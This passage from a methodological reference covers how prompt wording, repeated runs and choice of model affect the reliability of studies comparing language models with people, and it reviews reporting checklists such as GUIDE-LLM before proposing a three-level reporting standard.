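| 10 | 10 | 100 | 6.4 | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Ten calls spread over ten prompts give a much smaller error than 100 calls with one prompt. The error from runs depends only on the total number of calls, so spreading them over more prompts does not reduce precision. The main drawbacks are that good paraphrases take work to write and that, with only one run of each, variation between prompts can't be separated from variation between runs.

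To estimate the prompt variance, the researcher calculates the variance of the prompts' average scores and subtracts the part due to run noise. That part is the variance between runs of the same prompt, divided by the number of runs per prompt. If ten prompts are run ten times each, their averages have a variance of 66.5, and the runs within each prompt have a variance of 25, the estimate is 66.5 − 25/10 = 64, or a standard deviation of 8.

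Ten prompts are still a small sample. If the prompt shifts follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 5 to 15 points. With ten prompts, the interval for the model's average score should also be about ±2.26 standard errors instead of the usual ±1.96, or ±5.8 points.

All of this assumes that the researcher wants to know how the model would score under other reasonable wordings. A hospital that has settled on one prompt for its own chatbot doesn't need to know that. It can drop the prompt term and use all 100 calls on that prompt, as long as it makes no claims about other prompts.

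### How many prompts, models and runs?

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a recent tutorial, extends the calculation to several models. In its example, 120 learners of English each write to a professor asking for more time. Three models, acting as examiners and not participants, mark every message from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same marking guide and five runs of each, which makes 7,200 marks. All the data are simulated, so the estimates illustrate the method but don't show how many prompts a real study needs.

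When Kishore checked only whether the five runs of one configuration agreed, the reliability was about .93, where 1 is perfect. Many studies stop at this check. But if other researchers could reasonably have chosen different prompts or models, the differences between prompts and between models also count as error, and including them lowers the reliability of a single mark to .74.

| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per message | Reliability for ranking messages | Reliability for score levels |
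|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 | .67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 | .71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 | .78 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 | .84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 | .90 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 | .91 |

The last column is the relevant one for comparing with people's average score, because a lenient prompt raises every mark without changing the ranking. Five runs of one configuration help less than four calls spread over two prompts and two models. Increasing the number of calls from 12 to 60 by adding runs barely helps.

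The variance between models matters most, but its estimate is the least certain. With only three models, its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136, a roughly 200-fold range. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which are easy to add, and accepts that researchers will often have too few models to generalise from. They can then treat the three models as fixed and limit the claim to those three. This raises the reliability of the 12-call design for ranking messages from .93 to .98, but only because the claim is narrower.

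Kishore also biased the simulated models to give longer messages higher marks than the human examiners did. The combined marks still correlated at .88 with the human average and passed the usual tests of agreement. Averaging over prompts and models removes only errors that differ between them.

Real data show how much the answer depends on what the researcher measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a standard human creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, here a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times on each model. An automatic system scored the originality of the ideas, and a script counted them.

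| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Runs of the same model and prompt | 11% | 34% |

Both columns describe the same replies, but the prompt affects originality scores enough to be a concern, while the number of ideas varies mostly between models and runs. For a claim about a single model, the variation in the third row should be counted as part of the prompt's effect, because it comes from prompts that suit one model better than another.

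However, the 36% does not measure sensitivity to paraphrase, because five of the ten prompts offered real help, such as an example, a creative persona or a warning against generic ideas. Only four made minor changes, such as rephrasing or adding typing errors. Testing whether wording alone matters would require analysing only those four and the plain version.

Haase and colleagues compare the usual practice of running each prompt once to the fixed-effect fallacy, an old mistake in psychology. A researcher commits this fallacy by using a few words or pictures in an experiment and analysing the results as if no others existed, so that the quirks of those items look like a general effect.

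### When more data make the interval worse

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same theory to tests of AI systems. Messing treats items and prompts as random, meaning that they stand for others the researcher might have used. Messing treats model and temperature as fixed, because researchers usually choose them on purpose.

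One of Messing's examples uses 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, with three models as judges and five wordings of the judging prompt. A 95% interval should contain the right value 95% of the time, and here the right value was the average over all the judges and wordings. Intervals based on one judge and one wording did reasonably well with samples of 100 pairs. With 2,000 pairs they contained the right value only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed each interval around the result for that one judge and wording.

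Some published intervals are even narrower because they reflect only the variation between reruns of the same items. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computing tasks, there are 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, and the intervals do not overlap for four of them. When Messing also accounted for variation from the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

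Prompt wording mattered little in some of these examples. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it accounted for only 2.7% of the error variance, while the choice of questions accounted for about 80%. Messing based that calculation on four wordings and left out a fifth, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. Many replies to the fifth wording ended before reaching an answer, and marking them wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%.

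So the size of the prompt effect depends on which prompts count as versions of the same test. Messing requires the answer format to stay the same, whereas Kishore lets it vary along with other features that should make no difference to the mark. Messing's rule is safer for a comparison with people, because a reply that the script can't read is no evidence about the ability under study. But a researcher who had written only the prompt that this rule excludes would have badly underestimated the models, and extra runs of it would not have revealed the error.

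### Ten wordings with one run of each

The largest recent study of wording, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), is about political neutrality. In it, 11 models wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. A statistical classifier learned to distinguish the passages for and against, then placed each neutral one on the scale between them.

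The prompting language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation between combinations, and the model for 12%. Each language had only one translation, so the particular phrases may explain some of this difference. But systematic differences made up only 12% of all the variation. The other 88% was among the ten neutral passages from the same model, on the same topic and in the same language.

To test whether temperature caused the variation within the groups of ten, Amayuelas and colleagues had five of the models write the neutral passages again at temperature 0. The share of variation within the groups hardly changed, from 87.3% to 86.8%. They conclude that this variation comes from the prompts, since every passage in a group had a different prompt.

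The researchers had much less success in identifying which features of the prompts mattered. Each prompt combined a type of text, such as an editorial, with an aspect of the topic and a word that set the stance, such as "about" or "regarding". Together, these features explained 6.0% of the variation within groups. When each prompt was treated as a whole, the effects that all the models shared explained at most 45.3%. Most of the sensitivity to prompts therefore came from differences in wording whose effects the design couldn't separate, because each group used only ten of the 125 possible prompts.

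The evidence that the wording caused nearly all of the 88% is also weaker than they suggest. Each group had one passage per prompt, so *n_r* was 1 and the formula's two sources of error can't be separated. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but a trivial rewording can still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, much as a new draw would. The scoring adds noise too. Scores for single passages correlated with human ratings at about 0.34, while two human raters correlated with each other at 0.64.

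Running each prompt five times at the normal temperature would help show how much the wording matters. It would matter little if the five passages from one prompt differed as much as passages from different prompts. The study's conclusions about languages are safer, because they rest on averages over many passages. Averages for each language and topic had an estimated reliability of 0.93, compared with 0.40 for a single model's average on one topic in one language.

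### What the human side needs

A comparison with people requires giving them the same range of wordings as the models, and none of these studies did so. Suppose a model scores 70, 60 and 50 under three wordings. If people score 62, 52 and 42, the gap is 8 points each time, and the wording makes no difference to the comparison. If people score 52 under all three, the average gap is still 8, but it ranges from 18 points in the model's favour to 2 points against it. Anyone who tested only the model would see the same 20-point swing in both situations.

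The researcher should therefore assign people to the wordings at random and measure how much the gap varies. If each person sees one wording, the standard error of the average gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{gap}}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n_p\, n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}}{n_{\text{people}}}}$$

Suppose the gap between chatbot and people has a standard deviation of 8 points across wordings, and the standard deviation is 20 across people and 5 across repeated runs of the same wording. With ten wordings, ten runs of each and 100 people, the standard error of the gap is 3.3 points. Recruiting 1,000 people would lower it only to 2.7, while 1,000 people and a single wording would give 8.0. Past a certain point, adding another wording reduces the standard error more than adding hundreds of participants.

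The formula keeps variation between people separate from variation between runs. Repeated runs are more like one person answering again than like different people answering, so a researcher who wants to compare a model's consistency with people's has to retest some participants.

Test items are also a source of variation. Forty false-belief stories are a sample of the stories that could have been written, and a model may do well on these and badly on another forty. To support a claim about theory of mind, the analysis should treat the stories as a random factor, as Messing does with exam questions. Otherwise, the results apply only to those forty stories.

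A paper should state what its conclusions generalize to. A study with 500 people, 40 stories, ten wordings and one model might show how that model compares with people like those in the study on similar stories, however a sensible researcher phrases the questions. For claims about language models in general, though, its sample is only one model.

### Are identical instructions fair?

Giving people and models the same words sounds like the obvious way to be fair, but researchers disagree about it.

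Some argue that a comparison means little unless people and models take the same test and are marked by the same rules. They often criticise studies of grammar, some of which ask people whether a sentence is correct but, for the model, calculate which of two sentences is more probable. People have to judge each sentence alone, while the model only has to favour the better one of a pair, which can be much easier. These critics also worry that researchers who are allowed to adapt the prompt to the model can keep adapting it until they get the result they expected.

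Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, objects that identical text can give people an advantage. People in an experiment have often had instructions and practice, and they bring years of experience with tests and questionnaires. A bare prompt provides none of this. Lampinen re-examined a comparison that used sentences nested inside one another, in which only the people had received training for the task. When the models were given a short prompt that included examples, they did better than the people.

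The choice of prompt depends on the claim being tested, according to guidance Anna Ivanova published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in January 2025. A notice from her university, Georgia Tech (2025), describes the guidance as 14 considerations for designing and interpreting tests of the cognitive abilities of language-based AI. Ivanova considers it reasonable to look for the prompt that works best when the aim is to find out whether a model can pass a test at all. To find out whether a model behaves like people, she suggests varying the wording systematically and checking whether the changes affect the model and people in the same way. She also wants researchers to specify which people they mean, because models learn mostly from text by people in rich Western countries.

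Separating what a model can do from how it usually behaves resolves much of the dispute. Lampinen's worked examples are fair in a test of capability, as long as the people have had comparable help. They are harder to justify in a study of usual behavior, since users don't normally begin by giving the model worked examples.

Even identical instructions may not produce the same task. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) preregistered their experiments and gave the same instructions to five models and 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks. In one task, the player chooses from four decks of cards for 80 rounds and has to learn which decks pay best in the long run. All five models did significantly better than the people.

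The prompt for each round listed the model's earlier choices and their outcomes. People saw their score for the round and their running total, and apparently had to remember the rest. Some of the models' advantage could therefore come from having a written record. The researchers could test this by showing people the same record, or by showing the models only the latest result and the total.

They checked whether the models' behaviour depended on the prompt or the temperature. They tried up to 19 variants of each task, including medical and economic stories, different scoring and different descriptions of the player, and the general pattern held. But they ran these variants only on GPT-4o, ten times each, so the check provides little evidence about the other four models.

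If the budget allows, a researcher can test people and models both with and without practice instead of choosing a side. If the model does worse than people only when it alone lacks practice, Lampinen's explanation is probably right. If it does worse with or without practice, the bare prompt did not cause the gap.

### Fixing the choices in advance

Researchers who see the human results before they settle on a prompt can easily choose their conclusion, perhaps without noticing. Suppose a model's true average over all reasonable wordings is 8 points above people's, and the standard deviation across prompts is again 8 points. If researchers try ten prompts and keep the one closest to the human score, its score will be only about 1.5 points away on average, so a real difference will look like a match. If they keep the highest-scoring prompt instead, they will report a gap of about 20 points.

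The simplest protection is to fix the prompts, settings and parsing rule before anyone looks at the human data. That is impossible when the human results are already public, as in the many studies that reuse old experiments. In that case, the researcher can develop the prompt on some items and test it on the rest, and ideally on new items too.

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan before collecting the data, so readers can check that the prompt wording was chosen in advance. The plan should also state the largest difference from people that would count as a match, since almost any model would match if the margin were wide enough. Preregistering a single prompt stops researchers from choosing a convenient wording afterwards, but it doesn't reduce the prompt term in the error formula.

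To reduce that term, researchers need to use several paraphrases. Kishore advises having two experts confirm, before data collection, that the paraphrases mean the same thing. It also helps if the people who write them haven't seen how the model answers. The report should give the spread of scores across the paraphrases as well as the average, because two models with the same average can differ greatly in how much their scores depend on wording.

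Some choices, such as low and high reasoning effort, are not interchangeable in this way. They are different ways of using a model, and their average may describe a setting that nobody uses. A specification curve, which Cummins recommends for simulated surveys, suits these choices better because it shows the result under each one. The two methods work well together when each point on the curve is an average over the same set of paraphrases.

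The last safeguard is to repeat the study on the same model version before publication. Repeating it with the same prompts can detect small changes in the model or the service, because the prompt shifts cancel out. In the example with ten prompts and ten runs of each, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of only 0.7 points, so a difference of more than about 1.4 would suggest that something had changed. Repeating the study with ten new paraphrases is a better test of the conclusion. The choice of wording alone could then make the two averages differ by about 7 points, and if the gap between the chatbot and people still appears, it is much less likely to depend on the first ten prompts.

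## Reporting standards and a proposal for comparisons with people

Even a well-designed study is hard to check if its article leaves out the prompts or the model version, so several groups have written lists of what researchers should report. Of these, GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for the behavioural and social sciences, best fits studies that compare chatbots with people. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, published in the July issue of *Nature Human Behaviour*.

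### How experts chose the 14 items

The checklist came from a Delphi study, in which experts vote anonymously in successive rounds to find agreement. A core team of ten researchers drafted 29 items. In autumn 2025, 68 experts rated each item from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include). The team dropped the item on environmental impact, the only one with a negative average, and merged others until 22 remained. In the second round, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each item, and the checklist kept the 14 that more than two thirds voted to include.

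| Group | What researchers report | Votes to include |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Purpose of using the model | 97.5% |
| Scope | Degree of human supervision | 73.8% |
| Model and system | Provider, size, exact version and date of access | 100% |
| Model and system | Means of access, and whether prompts shared a conversation | 85.0% |
| Model and system | Settings and number of runs | 93.8% |
| Model and system | Customisation, such as further training or web search | 83.8% |
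| Model and system | Memory of earlier conversations | 78.8% |
| Prompts | Exact prompts | 98.8% |
| Prompts | System-wide instructions | 87.5% |
| Data | Handling of personal data | 75.0% |
| Validation | Human checks of the model's outputs | 85.0% |
| Validation | Processing of the outputs | 77.5% |
| Reproducibility | Code | 85.0% |
| Competing interests | Funding from AI companies and other ties to them | 72.5% |

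Researchers should report the model's full name, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. These names are easy to miscopy by hand. LMU Munich's *We introduce GUIDE-LLM* (2026), which announces the checklist, gives the same example as "gpt-4o-2024-11-2", without the final zero. A script that saves the model name with every reply would prevent these mistakes.

The items on access and memory help readers judge whether the runs were independent. The settings include temperature, top-p, seed and reasoning effort, and the number format of the weights if the researcher changed it.

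The template, *GUIDE-LLM*, explains each item. Researchers should give the full text of their prompts, including any worked examples. If they revised a prompt during the study, they should describe how much it changed and whether they had already seen some of the model's answers. They should describe under processing how they handled unreadable replies, whether they excluded any data, and how they combined several replies to one prompt. They should also state whether they have shared their code, but "no" is an acceptable answer.

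Eight items that failed the vote are now optional. They include a comparison with other models, prompts or methods (48.8% of the votes), the reasons for the prompt's design (36.2%) and conversation transcripts (66.2%, or 53 of 80 votes). One more vote would have put transcripts on the main checklist.

All eight optional items had positive average ratings in the first round, so these votes don't mean that the experts considered them unimportant. Several experts explained informally that they had favoured items that apply to almost every study. That makes sense for a checklist that also covers researchers who use a model to transcribe interviews. But a comparison with people can easily reach a different conclusion under another prompt, so some of the optional items are essential for these comparisons.

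The vote also has limits as evidence. The experts mostly chose from a list that the core team had written, and 68 of the 80 worked in North America or Europe. More importantly, their agreement shows what experienced researchers want to read in an article, but not whether the findings of articles with this information are more likely to replicate.

### Checklists in other fields

Medicine has its own reporting checklists. Feuerriegel and colleagues describe TRIPOD-LLM as focused on healthcare, with items on the medical task, the patients and the model's intended place in their care. Many of these items would make little sense for a personality questionnaire, and TRIPOD-LLM doesn't cover simulated participants. MI-CLEAR-LLM is a shorter checklist for studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare. It covers the exact prompts and the handling of repeated attempts, which also matter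 outside medicine.

Software engineers have written the most detailed advice. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, distinguish what researchers "must" do from what they "should" do. They cover seven types of study, including those that use models as simulated participants, and say researchers should compare simulated answers with real people's.

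Michaelov and colleagues offer a checklist of three questions. The first is whether any main claim depends on the model behaving the same way in future. If so, the researcher must also answer the second, whether the system is identifiable, stable and available to others, and the third, whether enough is known about it to support the claim. A claim that a model has some ability or trait counts as a claim about future behaviour, even if the article doesn't mention the future.

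The table compares the three lists that apply outside medicine:

| | GUIDE-LLM | Baltes and colleagues | Michaelov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several wordings of a prompt | Optional: describe any comparison | Should describe how they compared any versions they tested | Not included |
| Number of runs | Report it | Should repeat experiments and justify the number | Not included |
| Dates | Report the date of access | Must report the date of the experiment | Report the access or download date for open-weight models |
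| Raw outputs | Optional: transcripts | Should share full logs of prompts and replies | Not included |
| Open-weight baseline | Not included | Should include one; must in benchmark studies | No baseline, but a closed model usually needs a strong justification |

None of the three requires researchers to test more than one wording. An article could therefore meet every requirement in the table even if its results depend on a single sentence in the prompt.

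The lists also differ on how reviewers should treat omissions. Michaelov and colleagues consider it reasonable to reject an article that doesn't deal with the stability of its model or limit its claims accordingly. Baltes and colleagues usually treat a missing version or setting as a minor correction. They want reviewers to expect reasonable efforts but not to reject research for failing to do the impossible. Researchers can easily correct an omission if the details are in their notes, but not if nobody saved the replies or showed the prompt to the human participants, so they should read a reporting checklist before they collect any data.

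### What a comparison with people adds

These lists mostly cover the model. GUIDE-LLM's item on human validation, for example, is about people who check the model's outputs, and no item covers the people whose answers researchers compare with the model's.

A study that compares models with people should show side by side the text that people saw and the text that the model received. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether both had the same task. Even changing "looks for" to "thinks" shifted both people's and models' answers about false beliefs.

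The article should also explain what its sample size counts. A reader who saw only "n = 30" for Marks and Vollberg's simulated participants could easily mistake them for 30 independent minds.

Studies should report exclusions separately for people and the model. Hagendorff and colleagues left out 45 people who admitted using a language model or other help. Participants' use of language models will probably become more common, and if researchers don't notice it, they may partly be comparing a chatbot with itself. A model's refusals often concern particular questions, so a total for the whole study can hide a topic with almost no answers.

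If collection lasts for weeks, reporting the date of access is not enough. A researcher who collected half of the answers during Claude Opus 5's five unusually neutral days would have averaged two kinds of behaviour. Repeating some prompts during the collection period could have revealed this, whereas an accurate date range would not have.

### A proposed standard in three levels

The following standard is this reference's proposal, and no journal or scientific society has adopted it. It supplements GUIDE-LLM. It has three levels, and each includes the items of the levels before it. The minimum level applies to every study that compares a model with people and is enough for a claim that a model can do something. The recommended level is for claims about what a model typically does, and the general level is for claims about language models as a whole.

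| Level | What researchers do or report | Reason from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about what a model can do, what it typically does, or language models in general | GPT-4.5 won 73% of Turing test games with a persona and 36% without one |
| Minimum | 2. Give the model identifier, means of access, all settings, and first and last dates of collection | "GPT-3.5" meant text-davinci-003 in one study and a chat model in another |
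| Minimum | 3. Publish the full text that people and the model received | People read the criminal cases in Polish, and the models read them in English |
| Minimum | 4. List every prompt tried, with its results, and explain the final choice | Jones and Bergen's persona was the best of five, and the other scores would show how much depended on it |
| Minimum | 5. Give the number of runs, the rule for combining them, and what the sample size counts | A thousand runs gave a precise figure for GPT-3.5's politics, which changed completely when the options were reversed |
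| Minimum | 6. Count refusals, unreadable replies and exclusions for both sides in each condition | GPT-4 answered 97.6% of poll questions in March 2023 and 22.1% in June |
| Minimum | 7. Save and share every reply, including unusable ones | GPT-4's code score for June 2023 rose from 10% to 70% after Chen and colleagues removed the text around the code |
| Recommended | 8. Use about ten paraphrases, fix them before seeing the human results, and report the spread | GPT-4 did worse than people on the faux pas test with one question and gave the expected answer every time with another |
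| Recommended | 9. Assign people at random to the same wordings and orders | Reversing a question moved one model's answers by 33.7 points and people's by 4.6 |
| Recommended | 10. Include items on which a habitual answer is wrong | LLaMA2-70B beat people on the faux pas test largely because its usual answer matched the key |
| Recommended | 11. Repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start, middle and end of collection | At low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in 59% of runs in June 2026 and in none in August |
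| Recommended | 12. Run a stored open-weight model with the same script | This could have shown whether a faulty script caused the exact zeros in Liu's experiment |
| General | 13. Test about ten models from several developers and more than one generation | The order of evidence moved GPT-4o's guilt ratings by 1.23 points and GPT-5.2's by 0.23 |
| General | 14. Write new test items and analyse them as a sample of possible items | Davinci-003's score on false-belief tasks fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski rewrote the stories |
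| General | 15. Show the main result in an open-weight model that others can download | Oh and Demberg could test Takemoto's labels because LLaMa2 was still available |
| General | 16. Repeat the study with new paraphrases, preferably written by another team | "Let's think step by step" had helped by about 36% in an earlier study and by 0% in a later one |

The number of models in item 13 is a compromise. If differences between models were normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate for three models, and from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate for ten. Ten real models provide less information than this calculation suggests, because they are not fully independent.

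Items 8 to 12 cover how researchers carry out a study, which a pure reporting checklist would leave to them. The standard includes these items because some faults remain even when an article fully discloses its methods, as with the test of GPT-4 that contained only prime numbers.

### The standard applied to an invented study

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot forgives broken promises more readily than people do. They write 30 short stories in which a friend breaks a promise, and participants rate how likely they would be to forgive the friend on a scale from 1 to 7. The model and all the numbers are invented.

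| Item | What the researchers report |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | What this model typically does with these 30 stories |
| 2. Model | examplebot-2026-09-01, through the company's API; medium effort; no temperature setting; no memory; 2 to 16 November 2026 |
| 3. Texts | The same stories, questions and scale; the model's prompt also tells it to reply with one digit |
| 4. Prompts tried | Four drafts on six practice stories; the researchers kept the draft with the fewest unreadable replies and published the ratings from all four |
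| 5. Runs | 30 stories × 10 wordings × 10 runs = 3,000 replies from one model, averaged; 600 people |
| 6. Exclusions | Model: 41 refusals, 38 of them about a story involving stolen medicine, and 12 unreadable replies. People: 22 failed an attention check and 18 admitted using a chatbot, out of 640 |
| 7. Replies | All 3,000, in a public file |
| 8. Paraphrases | Ten, by colleagues who had seen no results; fixed on 26 October |
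| 9. People's wordings | One wording per person, 60 people for each |
| 10. Habitual answers | Ten stories that almost nobody forgives, so that a model that always gives high ratings would stand out |
| 11. Stability | 300 prompts on 2, 9 and 16 November; the average moved by at most 0.03 points, compared with 0.02 between two sets on the same day |
| 12. Control | A stored open-weight model received the same 300 prompts on the same days, and its average did not change |

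On average, the model's ratings are 0.6 points higher than people's. The gap ranges from 0.0 to 1.2 points across the ten wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 0.5 between runs and 1.2 between people. The formula for the gap then gives a standard error of 0.14. With only ten wordings, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. Leaving out the story about stolen medicine doesn't change the result.

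The researchers can conclude that this model was more forgiving than these people in November 2026, and that the finding doesn't depend on one phrase. They tested only one chatbot for this claim, so they can't conclude that chatbots in general are forgiving. If they had used only one wording, they could still have completed all 14 items of the GUIDE-LLM checklist. They could then have reported an effect twice as large if they had chosen the wording with the largest gap, or that the model was just like people if they had chosen the wording with no gap.

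### Objections to checklists

A checklist can't keep a withdrawn model available. Marks and Vollberg had this problem even with an open-weight model, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. They tested it through an online service in February 2026, but the provider withdrew it before they collected their main data in June. They had to report the February answers, which came from slightly different prompts, as preliminary evidence.

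Good records are still useful after a model becomes unavailable, because others can rescore the saved replies or give the same prompts to a newer model. But claims about the old model's typical behaviour can only be based on the prompts people tried while it was available.

Checklists also add work, and the experts behind GUIDE-LLM repeatedly asked for a short one. Feuerriegel and colleagues let researchers refer to sections of their own article instead of copying them into the form. When a model takes many steps on its own and listing every prompt would be impractical, they accept source code or a structured description.

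The standard proposed here takes more work than GUIDE-LLM. Much of the minimum level takes little effort if a script records the settings, dates and replies from the beginning. The recommended level requires time to write and check paraphrases, but not necessarily more runs or participants, because researchers can divide the same number among the wordings. The general level is expensive, but a small team can avoid that expense by making a narrower claim, which is often enough to answer its research question.

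The most serious objection to reporting checklists is that researchers may complete them without improving their studies. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge this danger but reply that papers often omit even basic details, such as exact model versions and prompts. That justifies a checklist, since readers can't judge a prompt they haven't seen, but it doesn't show that completing one will lead researchers to choose better prompts. In radiology, even reporting had not improved in the five months after TRIPOD-LLM appeared.

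Marks and Vollberg include a completed GUIDE-LLM checklist in their article and disclose several weaknesses. For example, the online service could send requests for the same model name to different versions or number formats over time. Disclosing these problems didn't solve them, and nobody can be sure of getting the same model again.

The same article also shows why replies are worth saving. Marks and Vollberg's script recorded the last number in a chatbot's reply as its rating. Grok 4.3 sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, so the script recorded a number from the explanation instead. Marks and Vollberg could find this error only because they had saved the replies. However, they had not saved replies that the script couldn't use, and 72 ratings and choices are missing because of such replies or failed requests. Following item 7 would have preserved any replies that did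 arrive.

There is little evidence yet of how widely researchers use GUIDE-LLM. LMU Munich announced the checklist in March 2026, and the article went online on 9 June. A University of Colorado database lists six citations of the article by Feuerriegel and colleagues, but researchers can cite a checklist without using it. At least one team, Marks and Vollberg, has completed the checklist for a comparison with human findings. Testing whether it improves reporting would require comparing articles submitted before and after its publication, but most studies planned since July 2026 have probably not appeared yet.
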